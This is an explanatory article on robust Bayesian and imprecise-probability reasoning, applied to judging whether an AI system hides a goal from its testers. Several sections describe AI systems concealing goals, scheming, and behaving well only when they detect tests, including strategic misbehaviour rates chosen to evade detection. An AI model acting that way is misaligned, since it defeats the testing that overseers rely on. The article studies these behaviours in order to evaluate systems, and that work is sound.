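# Robust Bayesian analysis, imprecise probabilities and maxmin expected utility for inferring hidden AI goals

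## Inferring a hidden goal from behaviour that may be staged

Robust Bayesian analysis, imprecise probability and maxmin expected utility are three related approaches to reasoning and decision-making under uncertainty. When the evidence does not single out one probability distribution, they represent a person's beliefs with a set of distributions instead of the one that ordinary Bayesian reasoning uses. Statisticians, philosophers and economists developed them in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly for statistical inference and economic choice.

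These methods are also relevant to AI safety. Developers train an AI system on data and feedback rather than programming its goals directly, so it could end up with a goal that nobody intended. They then test how it behaves. A *hidden goal* is a goal that an AI system pursues and conceals from its testers, and a *sincere system* is one without such a goal. Researchers use *scheming* for a narrower case, in which a system performs well during training so that it can gain power later.

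Good behaviour on a test is weak evidence against a hidden goal, because a system with such a goal may also behave well if it expects that misbehaviour would lead its developers to retrain it or keep it out of use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes older cases of the same pattern. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode for its duration. In another case, researchers using an evolutionary algorithm tried to eliminate digital organisms that replicated quickly by checking replication rates in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. Nobody designed the organisms to do this and they did not reason their way to it, so the problem does not depend on whether an AI system intends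 anything.

Training against bad behaviour does not remove the difficulty. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* points out that when the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have lost the goal or may only have learned to hide it better.

### Bayes' rule and a running example

Bayes' rule turns the probability that a person holds before a piece of evidence (the prior) into the one to hold afterwards (the posterior). Suppose that an observer gives a prior probability of 0.10 to the claim that a certain system has a hidden goal. The observer runs one test with two possible outcomes: a *clean result*, in which nothing suspicious turns up, or an *alarm*. A sincere system gives a clean result with probability 0.95, so about one sincere system in twenty sets off a false alarm. A system with a hidden goal gives a clean result with probability *q*, its *concealment rate*. The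 numbers are for illustration only. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives

P(hidden goal | clean) = 0.10*q* / (0.10*q* + 0.90 × 0.95).

With *q* = 0.6 this is 0.06/0.915, or about 0.066. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The prior odds of a hidden goal are 1 to 9, and a clean result multiplies them by *q*/0.95. This factor, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of the result if there is a hidden goal divided by its probability if there is none. A result with a ratio near 1 hardly changes the odds.

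The observer also has to decide something. Let deploying a sincere system be worth 1, let deploying a system with a hidden goal cost *L*, and let withholding the system be worth 0. If *p* is the current probability of a hidden goal, deployment is worth (1 − *p*) − *pL* on average. That is positive exactly when

*p* < 1/(1 + *L*).

For *L* = 10 the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. The prior of 0.10 is above it, so the observer would withhold the system before the test. After a clean result, the observer would deploy the system if *q* is 0.6 but not if *q* is 0.9, because the posterior is then about 0.095.

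| Concealment rate *q* | P(hidden goal) after a clean result | P(hidden goal) after an alarm | A clean result justifies deployment if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.023 | 0.64 | 42.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.47 | 14.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0 | 8.55 |

At *q* = 0.95 the test is worthless, since both kinds of system pass equally often. In the bottom row, a perfect concealer never sets off an alarm, so every alarm must come from a sincere system, and a clean result very slightly raises the odds of a hidden goal. At *q* = 0.6 an alarm is much stronger evidence than a clean result, because it multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by eight, while a clean result cuts them by only about a third.

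How much a clean test record lowers the probability that an AI is misaligned depends on whether the AI can tell tests from real use. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, starting from even odds that the assistant is misaligned. An aligned assistant never writes insecure code. If a misaligned assistant inserts a vulnerability in 1% of tasks, in tests and real use alike, it passes all the tests with probability 0.99 to the power 1,000, and a clean record brings the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use, it writes no insecure code in the tests, and the clean record leaves the odds at 50:50.

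They also consider an assistant that cannot tell tests from deployment and chooses its rate of misbehaviour to serve its own ends. If it gains nothing from complying once deployed, it does best by misbehaving in about one task in a thousand, which gives it a roughly 37% chance of passing all thousand tests. Starting from even odds, the posterior is then about 0.27. The same thousand clean results can therefore support a probability of almost zero, about a quarter or a half, depending only on what the company assumes about the assistant's strategy.

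In a variant of the model, the assistant sometimes sees a sure sign that it is in real use or in a test, and otherwise sees nothing informative. If real use often carries a sign, seeing none suggests a test. The assistant can then comply whenever it is unsure and wait for a sign of real use, so extra tests never catch it. If tests are what often carry a sign, an assistant that sees none will think it is probably in real use and act on its hidden goal, so a tester can catch it with a test that carries no sign.

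### The case for a single prior

The possibility of staged behaviour poses little difficulty for a Bayesian who holds a single distribution, because the system's strategy is uncertain and can be given a probability like any other uncertain quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this as the standard view, a normative one in which rational belief takes the form of a single probability function and learning means conditioning on the evidence.

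The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument for it in 1954, deriving probabilities from preferences. He considered a person who ranks options whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. He assumed that the ranking is complete (of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent), is transitive, and obeys the *sure-thing principle*: if two options lead to the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. From these assumptions and a few more technical axioms, Savage proved that the person ranks options by expected utility under exactly one probability distribution.

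The theorem matters here because a safety team has to decide whether to deploy. A team that would deploy at *L* = 10 and refuse at *L* = 20 is acting as if its probability of a hidden goal lay between 0.048 and 0.091, even if its members insist that they have no such number. They might as well write the number down, so that colleagues can challenge it and the team can revise it as evidence comes in.

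The scheme can handle an unknown concealment rate. The observer puts a distribution on *q* and averages over it, and for a single test only the average matters. Someone who is sure that *q* is 0.6 and someone who spreads belief evenly between 0.2 and 1 both give a probability of 0.066 to a hidden goal after one clean result. Suppose that results are independent from test to test once the kind of system and its *q* are fixed. After ten clean results the first observer's probability is about 0.001 and the second's about 0.021, because the run of clean results has shifted the second observer's belief towards systems that conceal well. After a hundred, the first observer is practically certain that the system is sincere, while the second's probability of a hidden goal has risen to 0.19. This is higher than before any tests, since a sincere system would probably have set off a false alarm by then.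 Neither observer has made a mistake. They disagree because their priors differed on very good concealers, about which an observer is likely to have the least evidence.

People who study scheming do give single probabilities for it. In an early and influential example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a subjective probability of about 25% that an AI system would perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. The estimate assumes that the system is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, and that its developers train it by the standard methods of the time on varied, long, real-world tasks. Carlsmith counted in favour of scheming that many different goals would make good training performance useful to a power-seeker. He counted against it the extra reasoning a schemer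 has to do and the doubt whether scheming would advance its goals at all.

Carlsmith called the figure "a rough stab". It is a prior, because it describes a class of future systems before anyone has tested a particular one. If it replaces 0.10 in the running example, the probability after a clean result with *q* = 0.6 is 0.17, and deployment is worthwhile only for *L* below 4.75. In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, set out how various kinds of evidence would change his own estimate, which is the Bayesian programme in its simplest form.

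AI developers' risk reports follow the same outline, mostly without the numbers. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and listed the general claims that the report relies on. The first is that a model trained by Anthropic's current practices is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The second is that the alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals. The third is that the model is "very unlikely" to be able to hide them from that assessment. These claims correspond closely to a prior, a clean result and a low *q*, respectively.

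The posterior depends mostly on the third claim. If "relatively unlikely" means 0.10 and "very unlikely" means *q* = 0.05, the posterior is about 0.006. Raising *q* alone to 0.5 gives 0.055, about nine times higher. The company's more recent judgements are also verbal. According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026), in August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company updated on evidence, but nobody can compare a "low" with 1/(1 + *L*), and the rating covers the overall risk of harm, which is broader than the probability of a hidden goal.

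Completeness is the least plausible of Savage's assumptions for this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a degree of belief about the climate in 2080, which could as well be 0.75001 as 0.75. It also reports the philosopher Mark Kaplan's distinction between indifference and indecision. Slightly improving one of two options settles the choice for someone who is indifferent between them, but often fails to for someone who is undecided. Kaplan objects that someone who forces a complete ranking out of thin evidence is "not giving evidence its due". A team that has never caught a good concealer has this kind of thin evidence about *q*.

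### The case for assuming the worst

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, studied the *minimax* rule, which needs no prior. Someone following this rule works out the greatest expected loss of each available procedure across all possible states of the world, then chooses the procedure for which that loss is smallest.

In the running example, an observer who follows minimax withholds the system for every positive *L*, however small, even after a thousand clean results. Withholding loses nothing in any state. Deploying after a clean result gains 0.95 on average if the system is sincere, and loses *qL* on average if it has a hidden goal. If *q* could be anything up to 1, the worst case is a loss of *L*. Every other procedure that ever deploys has some state in which it loses on average. Wald also proved that, under broad conditions, the minimax procedure is optimal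 under a particular prior, called the *least favourable* prior. Here, a prior that assigns probability 1 to a hidden goal is least favourable.

Minimax would be an absurd policy for weather or manufacturing defects, but the case for it is stronger when the unknown quantity is somebody's choice. A system with a hidden goal sets its own concealment rate, within the limits of its ability, and benefits when the observer underestimates that rate. If an observer estimates a rate of 0.6 from systems caught in the past, that estimate is not guaranteed to hold for a more capable system that knows how it was made. Minimax gives a guarantee that holds whatever the system does.

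Alignment researchers often reason this way, and the essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for doing so. One is that something is optimising against the observer. If ten clever people search an unaligned AI's proposed actions for traps, the AI will probably find a trap that they miss, even if dangerous actions are a small share of all possible actions. Another reason comes from cryptography. Designers of encryption assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't believe it, because a method that survives that assumption will also work in milder conditions. Some researchers also concentrate on bad scenarios because they expect their work to make the most difference there.

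The last two are reasons for choosing what to work on. They do not show that the worst case is likely, so someone deciding whether to deploy a particular system cannot rely on them. The first is relevant to part of that decision, but *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* does not extend it to the training process. A misaligned AI works against its overseers, so blocking some of its strategies and leaving others open achieves little. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model during training, does not work against them, so what matters there is how common misaligned models are among those it might produce. If half of those models were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half.

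The same distinction applies to the running example. The adversary chooses the concealment rate *q*, but not the prior of 0.10, which is an estimate of what training tends to produce. The case for worst-case reasoning is therefore strong for *q* and much weaker for the prior, yet minimax treats both the same way.

Savage suggested in 1951 minimising the greatest *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible result in the true state, which also counts what withholding gives up. Leaving the test aside, an observer who deploys with probability *d* has a regret of 1 − *d* if the system is sincere and *dL* if it has a hidden goal. The larger of the two is smallest at *d* = 1/(1 + *L*). For *L* = 10, the observer deploys with probability 1/11, choosing by lot. This answer is less extreme than Wald's, but it still makes no use of the 0.10, and a safety team would probably struggle to defend the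 lottery afterwards.

### A set of priors

An observer who accepts this division could keep the 0.10 but say only that *q* lies between 0.2 and 1. That gives a *set of priors*, usually written Γ, which contains all the probability distributions that the observer does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule. The smallest and largest probabilities that any member gives to a claim are its *lower* and *upper probability*.

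After one clean result, the lower probability of a hidden goal in this example is 0.023 and the upper is 0.105. Every member of the committee favours deployment if *L* is below 8.55 and withholding if *L* is above 42.75. Between those values the members disagree, and the observer needs another rule to decide.

Both earlier positions are limiting cases. If the set contains only the distribution with *q* = 0.6, the observer is a single-prior Bayesian with a posterior of 0.066. The other limit is the *vacuous set*, which contains every possible distribution over both the presence of a hidden goal and the concealment rate. One member gives probability 1 to a perfectly concealed hidden goal and another gives probability 1 to sincerity, so the posterior probability of a hidden goal after a clean result ranges from 0 to 1. An observer who judges each option by the distribution least favourable to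 it will then withhold for every positive *L*, as Wald's rule requires.

The idea of working with a set of probabilities is older than its three best-known forms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, the mathematician I. J. Good was an early advocate, who held that most subjective probabilities belong "only to some interval of values". The philosopher Isaac Levi defended sets of probabilities from the 1970s on. Statisticians developed robust Bayesian analysis from the 1950s, and James Berger did much to give it its modern form in the 1980s. Its Γ-minimax rule applies Wald's minimax idea only to the priors in the set Γ. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility, which ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. This accommodates the preference for known odds that Daniel Ellsberg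 had described in 1961. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) presents a theory that starts from the highest price a person is willing to pay for an uncertain payoff.

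## Robust Bayesian analysis and the Γ-minimax rule

Robust Bayesians accept Bayes' rule and the use of prior information, but they doubt that anyone's information singles out one prior from the many that resemble it. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that people can judge one probability to be larger than another but cannot judge exact probabilities, so a Bayesian should have "upper and lower betting probabilities" (quoted in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019). Herbert Robbins had already proposed the Γ-minimax rule in 1951. Peter Huber worked out in 1973 how far a posterior can move when the prior is partly wrong, and Berger later built on such results. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) quotes Berger's standard that an answer is good only if every reasonable prior, combined with every reasonable model of the data, would give roughly the same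 answer.

Robust Bayesian analysis has two uses, and Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read review both in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*. One is sensitivity analysis, which shows how an answer varies over the set of priors. The other is choosing an action when the answer varies too much to determine which action to take, and Γ-minimax is a rule for making that choice.

### The range of posteriors

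With the prior fixed at 0.10 and *q* anywhere from 0.2 to 1, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result ranges from 0.023 to 0.105, as before. Priors that spread probability over several values of *q* do not widen this range, because only the average of *q* matters for one test. After an alarm, the range widens to between 0 and 0.64.

A robust Bayesian then checks whether the decision changes anywhere within the range. With *L* = 5, deployment is the better choice if the probability of a hidden goal is below 1/6 (about 0.167). The whole range after a clean result is below that threshold, so the observer can deploy without knowing *q*. With *L* = 20, the threshold is 0.048, which is inside the range, so the decision depends on the unknown value of *q*.

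Lavine calculated such ranges for predicting the next in a series of trials that each succeed or fail. The base prior treats every success rate as equally likely, and the set contains every prior whose density is between half and twice the base density. Before any trials, the upper probability of a success is 0.67. It falls to 0.58 after five successes and five failures, and to 0.56 after ten of each. The predictions from the different priors converge because every trial gives direct information about the unknown rate. A clean result, however, gives information about *q* only if the system has a hidden goal, and we don't know whether it has one.

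### Contaminating a base prior

Instead of listing the priors they would accept, statisticians often start from one prior and ask what happens if it is slightly wrong. The ε-contamination class contains every distribution of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + ε*Q*.

Here π₀ is the base prior, *Q* is any distribution from a chosen class of "contaminations", and ε is a number between 0 and 1. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) interprets ε as how much error in π₀ the statistician considers possible. Huber had already popularized the same construction as a model of data containing a small share of gross errors.

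If *Q* can be anything at all, there are simple formulas for the highest and lowest posterior probability of a claim. Let *m*₀ be the probability that π₀ gives to the evidence, and *p*₀ the posterior probability that it gives to the claim. Let *s* be the highest probability of the evidence in any state where the claim is true, and *t* the highest in any state where it is false. Then

upper posterior = [(1 − ε)*m*₀*p*₀ + ε*s*] / [(1 − ε)*m*₀ + ε*s*],

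lower posterior = (1 − ε)*m*₀*p*₀ / [(1 − ε)*m*₀ + ε*t*].

The formulas come from placing the contamination where it moves the posterior most. The posterior is highest when all the contamination is on a state in which the claim is true and the evidence is as probable as possible. After a clean result, that state is a hidden goal with perfect concealment. Contamination on a hidden goal that always sets off the alarm would leave the posterior unchanged, because the clean result rules that state out. The posterior is lowest when all the contamination is on sincerity.

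Suppose π₀ assigns probability 0.10 to a hidden goal with *q* = 0.6, and ε = 0.1. For a clean result, *m*₀ = 0.915, *m*₀*p*₀ = 0.06, *s* = 1 and *t* = 0.95. The upper posterior probability is (0.054 + 0.1)/(0.8235 + 0.1), or about 0.167, and the lower is 0.054/(0.8235 + 0.095), or about 0.059. Under the base prior alone, the posterior is 0.066. After an alarm, the posterior ranges from 0.44 to 0.77 over the same class.

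*Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* (Wasserman and Kadane, 1990) proves an upper bound on the posterior for general sets of priors. The bound can be too high, because one prior may make the claim fit the evidence best while another makes the claim's negation fit it worst. For sets that meet some technical conditions, the bound is exact if and only if the upper probability of "A or B" never exceeds the upper probability of A plus that of B, minus that of "A and B". *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (2023) explains that the ε-contamination class satisfies this condition, so its bounds are exact.

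The upper figure of 0.167 is well above the 0.105 that came from letting *q* range from 0.2 to 1, even though ε is only 0.1, because arbitrary contaminations also let the prior of 0.10 vary. *Q* may put all its probability on hidden goals or none of it, so the probability of a hidden goal before the test can be anything from 0.09 to 0.19. If the observer admits only contaminations that themselves give 0.10 to a hidden goal, the range after a clean result shrinks to between 0.059 and 0.070. Almost all of the increase at the top therefore came from doubt about how often training produces hidden goals, not from doubt about concealment, so someone who wants to be cautious about deception in particular could easily misread the wider range.

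Statisticians have also restricted the shape of the contaminations, because allowing every contamination admits many priors that no one would defend. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, calculated posterior ranges when *Q* must have a single peak. In the running example, suppose *Q* still gives 0.10 to a hidden goal but its density for *q* must peak at 0.6. The posterior is then highest when *Q* spreads *q* evenly between 0.6 and 1, and the upper posterior falls from 0.070 to 0.068. The restriction makes little difference here because, with one test result, the posterior depends on the distribution of *q* only through its average.

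Berger and Berliner gave more attention to another use of the class, which is to pick the prior that makes the observed data most probable and continue with that prior alone. This works badly for staged behaviour. A perfect concealer gives a clean result with probability 1, and a sincere system does so with probability 0.95, so after a clean result the method puts all the contamination on perfect concealment and gives a posterior of 0.167. After an alarm, it puts all the contamination on a system that conceals nothing and gives 0.77. In both cases it picks the most alarming prior in the class because that prior fits the data better, though only slightly better in the first case and much better in the second.

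### The Γ-minimax rule

When the ends of a range favor different actions, the Γ-minimax rule chooses by the worst case within Γ. Let *r*(π, δ) be the expected loss of a procedure δ under the prior π, averaged over states and possible test results. The Γ-minimax procedure is the δ that minimizes the largest *r*(π, δ) over all π in Γ. In terms of payoffs, it is the procedure with the highest minimum expected payoff over Γ. Vidakovic (2000), in *Γ-Minimax*, describes it as a paradigm for conservative robust Bayesians.

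A procedure here is a plan, made before the test, that assigns an action to each possible result. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) notes that statisticians nearly always use "Gamma minimax" in this sense. Lim (2026) shows in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that an observer who waits for the result and then judges each action by its worst case over the updated set may choose differently.

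*Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) treats the problem as a zero-sum game in which the decision-maker picks an action and Nature picks a distribution from Γ. The Γ-minimax procedure is the decision-maker's best plan if they have to commit first. If Nature has to commit first, it picks the *least favourable prior*, the member of Γ for which the decision-maker's lowest achievable expected loss is highest.

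Committing first never helps either side. If it also harms neither, and both a Γ-minimax procedure and a least favourable prior exist, the two form a *saddle point*, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The Γ-minimax procedure is then also the Bayes procedure for the least favourable prior. *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems* (Delatte, 2026) gives general conditions for this. Γ must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The available procedures must form a closed, convex set, which in practice means allowing the decision-maker to choose at random. The remaining conditions concern continuity and ensure that some prior in Γ attains the worst case. They can fail when the parameter is unbounded. For example, if Γ contains every prior for an unbounded normal mean, there is no least favourable prior. The running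 example meets all the conditions because it has two actions and two test results, and *q* is confined to an interval.

### Working the rule at *L* = 5

Take the set in which a hidden goal has probability 0.10 and *q* lies between 0.2 and 1. An observer who follows the test deploys after a clean result and withholds after an alarm. On average, this plan gains 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 from sincere systems and loses 0.10 × 5*q* = 0.5*q* to systems with a hidden goal. The table compares this plan with the other three.

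| Procedure | Payoff at *q* = 0.2 | Payoff at *q* = 0.6 | Payoff at *q* = 1 | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always deploy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Deploy only after a clean result | 0.755 | 0.555 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy only after an alarm | −0.355 | −0.155 | 0.045 | −0.355 |

A Bayesian who is sure that *q* is 0.6 follows the test, expecting 0.555 instead of 0.40. Γ-minimax selects "always deploy", so the observer would deploy even after an alarm, although the probability of a hidden goal is then 0.64 under some priors in the set.

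This result is odd for a rule that is supposed to be cautious. It arises because the worst case for an observer who follows the test is a perfect concealer, in which case every alarm is false. Withholding after an alarm then loses 0.045 of value from sincere systems and stops no system with a hidden goal. The guarantee protects the observer against relying on a bad test, but it does not make the observer more reluctant to deploy.

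Randomizing does not help. Suppose the observer deploys with probability *a* after a clean result and with probability *b* after an alarm. At *q* = 0.95, where the test is uninformative, this plan yields 0.40 × (0.95*a* + 0.05*b*), which equals 0.40 only if *a* = *b* = 1. No plan can therefore guarantee more than 0.40, and always deploying yields exactly 0.40 for every *q*.

The argument does not depend on *L* = 5. As long as Γ fixes the probability of a hidden goal and contains a prior under which the test is worthless, Γ-minimax cannot improve on having no test. If that probability is 0.10, Γ-minimax deploys every system when *L* is below 9 and withholds every system when *L* is above 9.

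The least favourable priors at *L* = 5 are all those with an average *q* of at least 0.91. This illustrates Delatte's warnings that there can be more than one least favourable prior and that a Bayes procedure for such a prior need not be Γ-minimax. At an average of exactly 0.91, following the test earns 0.40 and so does always deploying, so both are Bayes procedures, but only the policy of always deploying guarantees 0.40 across the whole set.

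The observer could avoid this result by making a fairly modest extra judgement. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) defines Γ as all the priors that satisfy a list of constraints, which can include limits on averages. If the observer accepts that *q* averages at most 0.8, following the test guarantees 0.455 and beats always deploying. The observer can still give perfect concealers some weight, as long as it is limited. Choosing Γ then involves judging whether such a limit can be justified for a system that may be trying to deceive its testers, which no decision rule can settle.

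Replacing payoffs with regret, as Savage suggested, does not change the ranking here. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain that the two versions of Γ-minimax can differ because the expected payoff of someone who knew the true state varies between priors. In this set, that payoff is 0.90 under every prior, the probability that the system is sincere. The maximum expected regret is 0.50 for always deploying and 0.545 for following the test, so always deploying still ranks first.

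The shape of the set matters. With the earlier ε-contamination class (*q* = 0.6 in the base prior, ε = 0.1 and arbitrary contaminations), Γ-minimax follows the test whenever *L* is between 1.125 and just under 5. At *L* = 4, following the test guarantees about 0.15, always deploying guarantees 0.05 and never deploying guarantees 0. This class allows more doubt about the 0.10 prior probability of a hidden goal, but nine-tenths of every member is still the base prior. The average concealment rate among systems with a hidden goal therefore never exceeds 0.81, so no member makes the test worthless. At *L* = 5 the possible loss from a hidden goal becomes slightly too large, and Γ-minimax withholds every system. Γ-minimax therefore recommends opposite actions for the two sets at the same stakes, and neither recommendation uses the test.

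### A prior over the priors

A Bayesian who prefers a single prior can object that the set Γ is unnecessary. An observer who is unsure which prior in Γ is right can assign each one a probability. Averaging the priors with those probabilities as weights gives one ordinary prior, just as averaging over an unknown *q* does. Statisticians call a model built in such layers *hierarchical*.

The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about where the weights come from. Robust Bayesians reply that someone who cannot state a precise probability for a concealment rate is unlikely to have precise probabilities for distributions over concealment rates. If the weights are also uncertain, the observer has a set of weightings, and averaging the priors under each one gives a set of priors again. Good's remark about exact probabilities applies to the weights as much as to the priors.

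The objection still has some practical merit, because vagueness about the weights may widen the range of posteriors less than vagueness about *q* does. Suppose every weighting the observer finds reasonable gives an average *q* between 0.5 and 0.7. The posterior after a clean result then lies between 0.055 and 0.076, a much narrower range than 0.023 to 0.105. An observer who can honestly make that judgement should use it. However, it is a new judgement about how well systems conceal their goals, and adding a layer to the model provides no evidence for it. After many clean results, the posterior also depends heavily on the weight given to very good concealers, which the average *q* does not determine.

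*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes a method that keeps a single prior for the quantities that data can inform. For the rest, it admits every prior consistent with the model's restrictions and takes the worst case. The chosen policy then does not depend on a choice of prior that data could never revise. The running example has a similar structure if the 0.10 rests on evidence about training and there is no comparable evidence for *q*.

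### A least favourable prior that nobody believes

Another objection is that Γ-minimax leads people to act as if they held a belief they would reject if it were stated. Lim and Park show how serious this can be when the set contains every prior. In an example they take from the economist Jörg Stoye, 550 of 1,000 patients (55%) recover on an old treatment and 99 of 100 (99%) recover on a new one. The procedure that minimises the greatest regret still chooses the old treatment, because it counts each treatment's recoveries in excess of half its patients, which gives 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new one.

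Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior in this example puts the true difference between the recovery rates at about 2.3 percentage points. The data show a difference of 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. To justify the choice by Bayesian reasoning, a doctor would have to be certain before the trial that the difference was about 2.3 points, which the results make almost impossible to believe.

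Lim and Park also give the usual robust Bayesian reply, which is that when the statistician specifies Γ in advance, the whole set represents the statistician's beliefs and the least favourable prior is only a by-product of the calculation. The running example supports this. A prior that is certain of *q* = 1 is least favourable at *L* = 5 but not at *L* = 20, while one that is certain of *q* = 0.6 is least favourable at *L* = 20 but not at *L* = 5. Raising the stakes is not evidence about concealment, so these priors cannot record what the observer believes about it.

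This reply explains why the observer does not have to believe the least favourable prior, but it does not show that acting on it is wise. If everyone agrees that the prior is absurd, it should not have been in Γ, and the remedy is to choose a smaller set. That works well for the medical trial, where the problem comes from admitting every possible prior, but it is harder to apply to hidden goals. A prior with an average concealment rate of 0.91 or more would be strange for a manufacturing fault, but it is reasonable to fear such a rate from a capable system that knows how its testers work. An observer with no grounds for excluding that prior has to accept that the Γ-minimax decision will not depend on the test result.

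## Walley's imprecise probabilities

A robust Bayesian uses a set of priors because they are unsure which one is right. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) does not assume that a right prior exists. Someone with little evidence on a question may have no exact degree of belief about it, however long they reflect, and a range then describes their state of mind correctly. "There are limits to the power of reason," Walley wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His theory therefore starts from the bets a person would accept and derives the set of probabilities from them.

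### Buying and selling prices

A ticket might pay 1 if a system has a hidden goal and 0 if it does not. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked people for their *fair price* for such a ticket, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell it, and took that price to be their probability. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, credits Cedric Smith (1961) and Peter Williams (1975) with the idea of allowing two prices instead. In Wheeler's example, someone will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it wins, and will sell it for 70 cents or more. They are not committed to buying or selling at prices in between.

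Walley extended this from tickets to *gambles*. A gamble *f* is a bounded payoff that depends on an unknown state of the world, measured in units where two are worth exactly twice as much as one. The *lower prevision* of *f*, written P̲(*f*), is the highest price at which a person is willing to buy it. (Strictly, they will buy at any price below P̲(*f*), and the theory leaves open what they do at P̲(*f*) itself.) The *upper prevision* P̄(*f*) is the lowest price at which they are willing to sell it. For a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, these prices are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

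Selling *f* for 0.70 changes a person's wealth in exactly the same way as buying −*f* for −0.70. The two kinds of price are therefore *conjugate*:

P̄(*f*) = −P̲(−*f*).

For tickets, the upper probability of a hidden goal is therefore 1 minus the lower probability of sincerity. Someone who sells the hidden-goal ticket for no less than 0.70 should pay up to 0.30 for a ticket on sincerity. Because of conjugacy, the theory can be stated using lower previsions alone.

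Deployment is a gamble in Walley's sense, yielding either 1 or −*L*, and the safety team has to decide on what terms to accept it.

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that a gap between the two prices may not reflect belief, since some people accept only extremely favourable bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the objection has some merit, but weighs it against the danger that forcing a person to name a single price misrepresents what they believe.

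### Avoiding sure loss and coherence

Walley placed two conditions on prices. The weaker one, *avoiding sure loss*, is that no combination of purchases a person is willing to make may lose money in every state. For any gambles *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, with repeats allowed, the total gain

[*f*₁ − P̲(*f*₁)] + … + [*f*ₙ − P̲(*f*ₙ)]

must be at least 0 in some state. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, gives a minimal violation with two possible outcomes and a lower probability of 0.6 for each. An observer with these prices would pay 0.6 for a ticket on a hidden goal and 0.6 for a ticket on sincerity. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the observer spends 1.2 to receive 1.

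*Coherence* is stronger. It requires each stated buying price to be as high as the person's other commitments imply. Suppose an observer distinguishes hidden goals that a system conceals badly from those it conceals well. The observer would pay 0.02 for a ticket on a badly concealed goal and 0.03 for a ticket on a well concealed one, but only 0.04 for a ticket on a hidden goal of either kind. Nobody can turn these prices into a certain profit, so the observer avoids sure loss. But buying the two separate tickets for 0.05 in total brings exactly the same payoff as the single ticket, so the observer is already willing to pay 0.05 for it. The stated price of 0.04 is incoherent. In symbols, coherence requires that

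[*f*₁ − P̲(*f*₁)] + … + [*f*ₙ − P̲(*f*ₙ)] − *m*[*f*₀ − P̲(*f*₀)]

is at least 0 in some state, for every whole number *m* ≥ 0 and every choice of gambles. In the example, with *m* = 1 and the single ticket as *f*₀, it is −0.01 in every state.

If a person has a price for every gamble, coherence reduces to three rules:

- P̲(*f*) is at least the smallest payoff of *f*.
- P̲(λ*f*) = λP̲(*f*) for every positive number λ.
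- P̲(*f* + *g*) ≥ P̲(*f*) + P̲(*g*).

De Finetti's theory has an equals sign in the last rule, which makes the prices the expected payoffs under a single probability distribution. Walley's inequality allows for gambles that hedge each other. A cautious buyer may value a ticket on a hidden goal and a ticket on sincerity at only 0.3 each, but the pair is worth 1 because it is certain to pay 1.

### The lower envelope theorem

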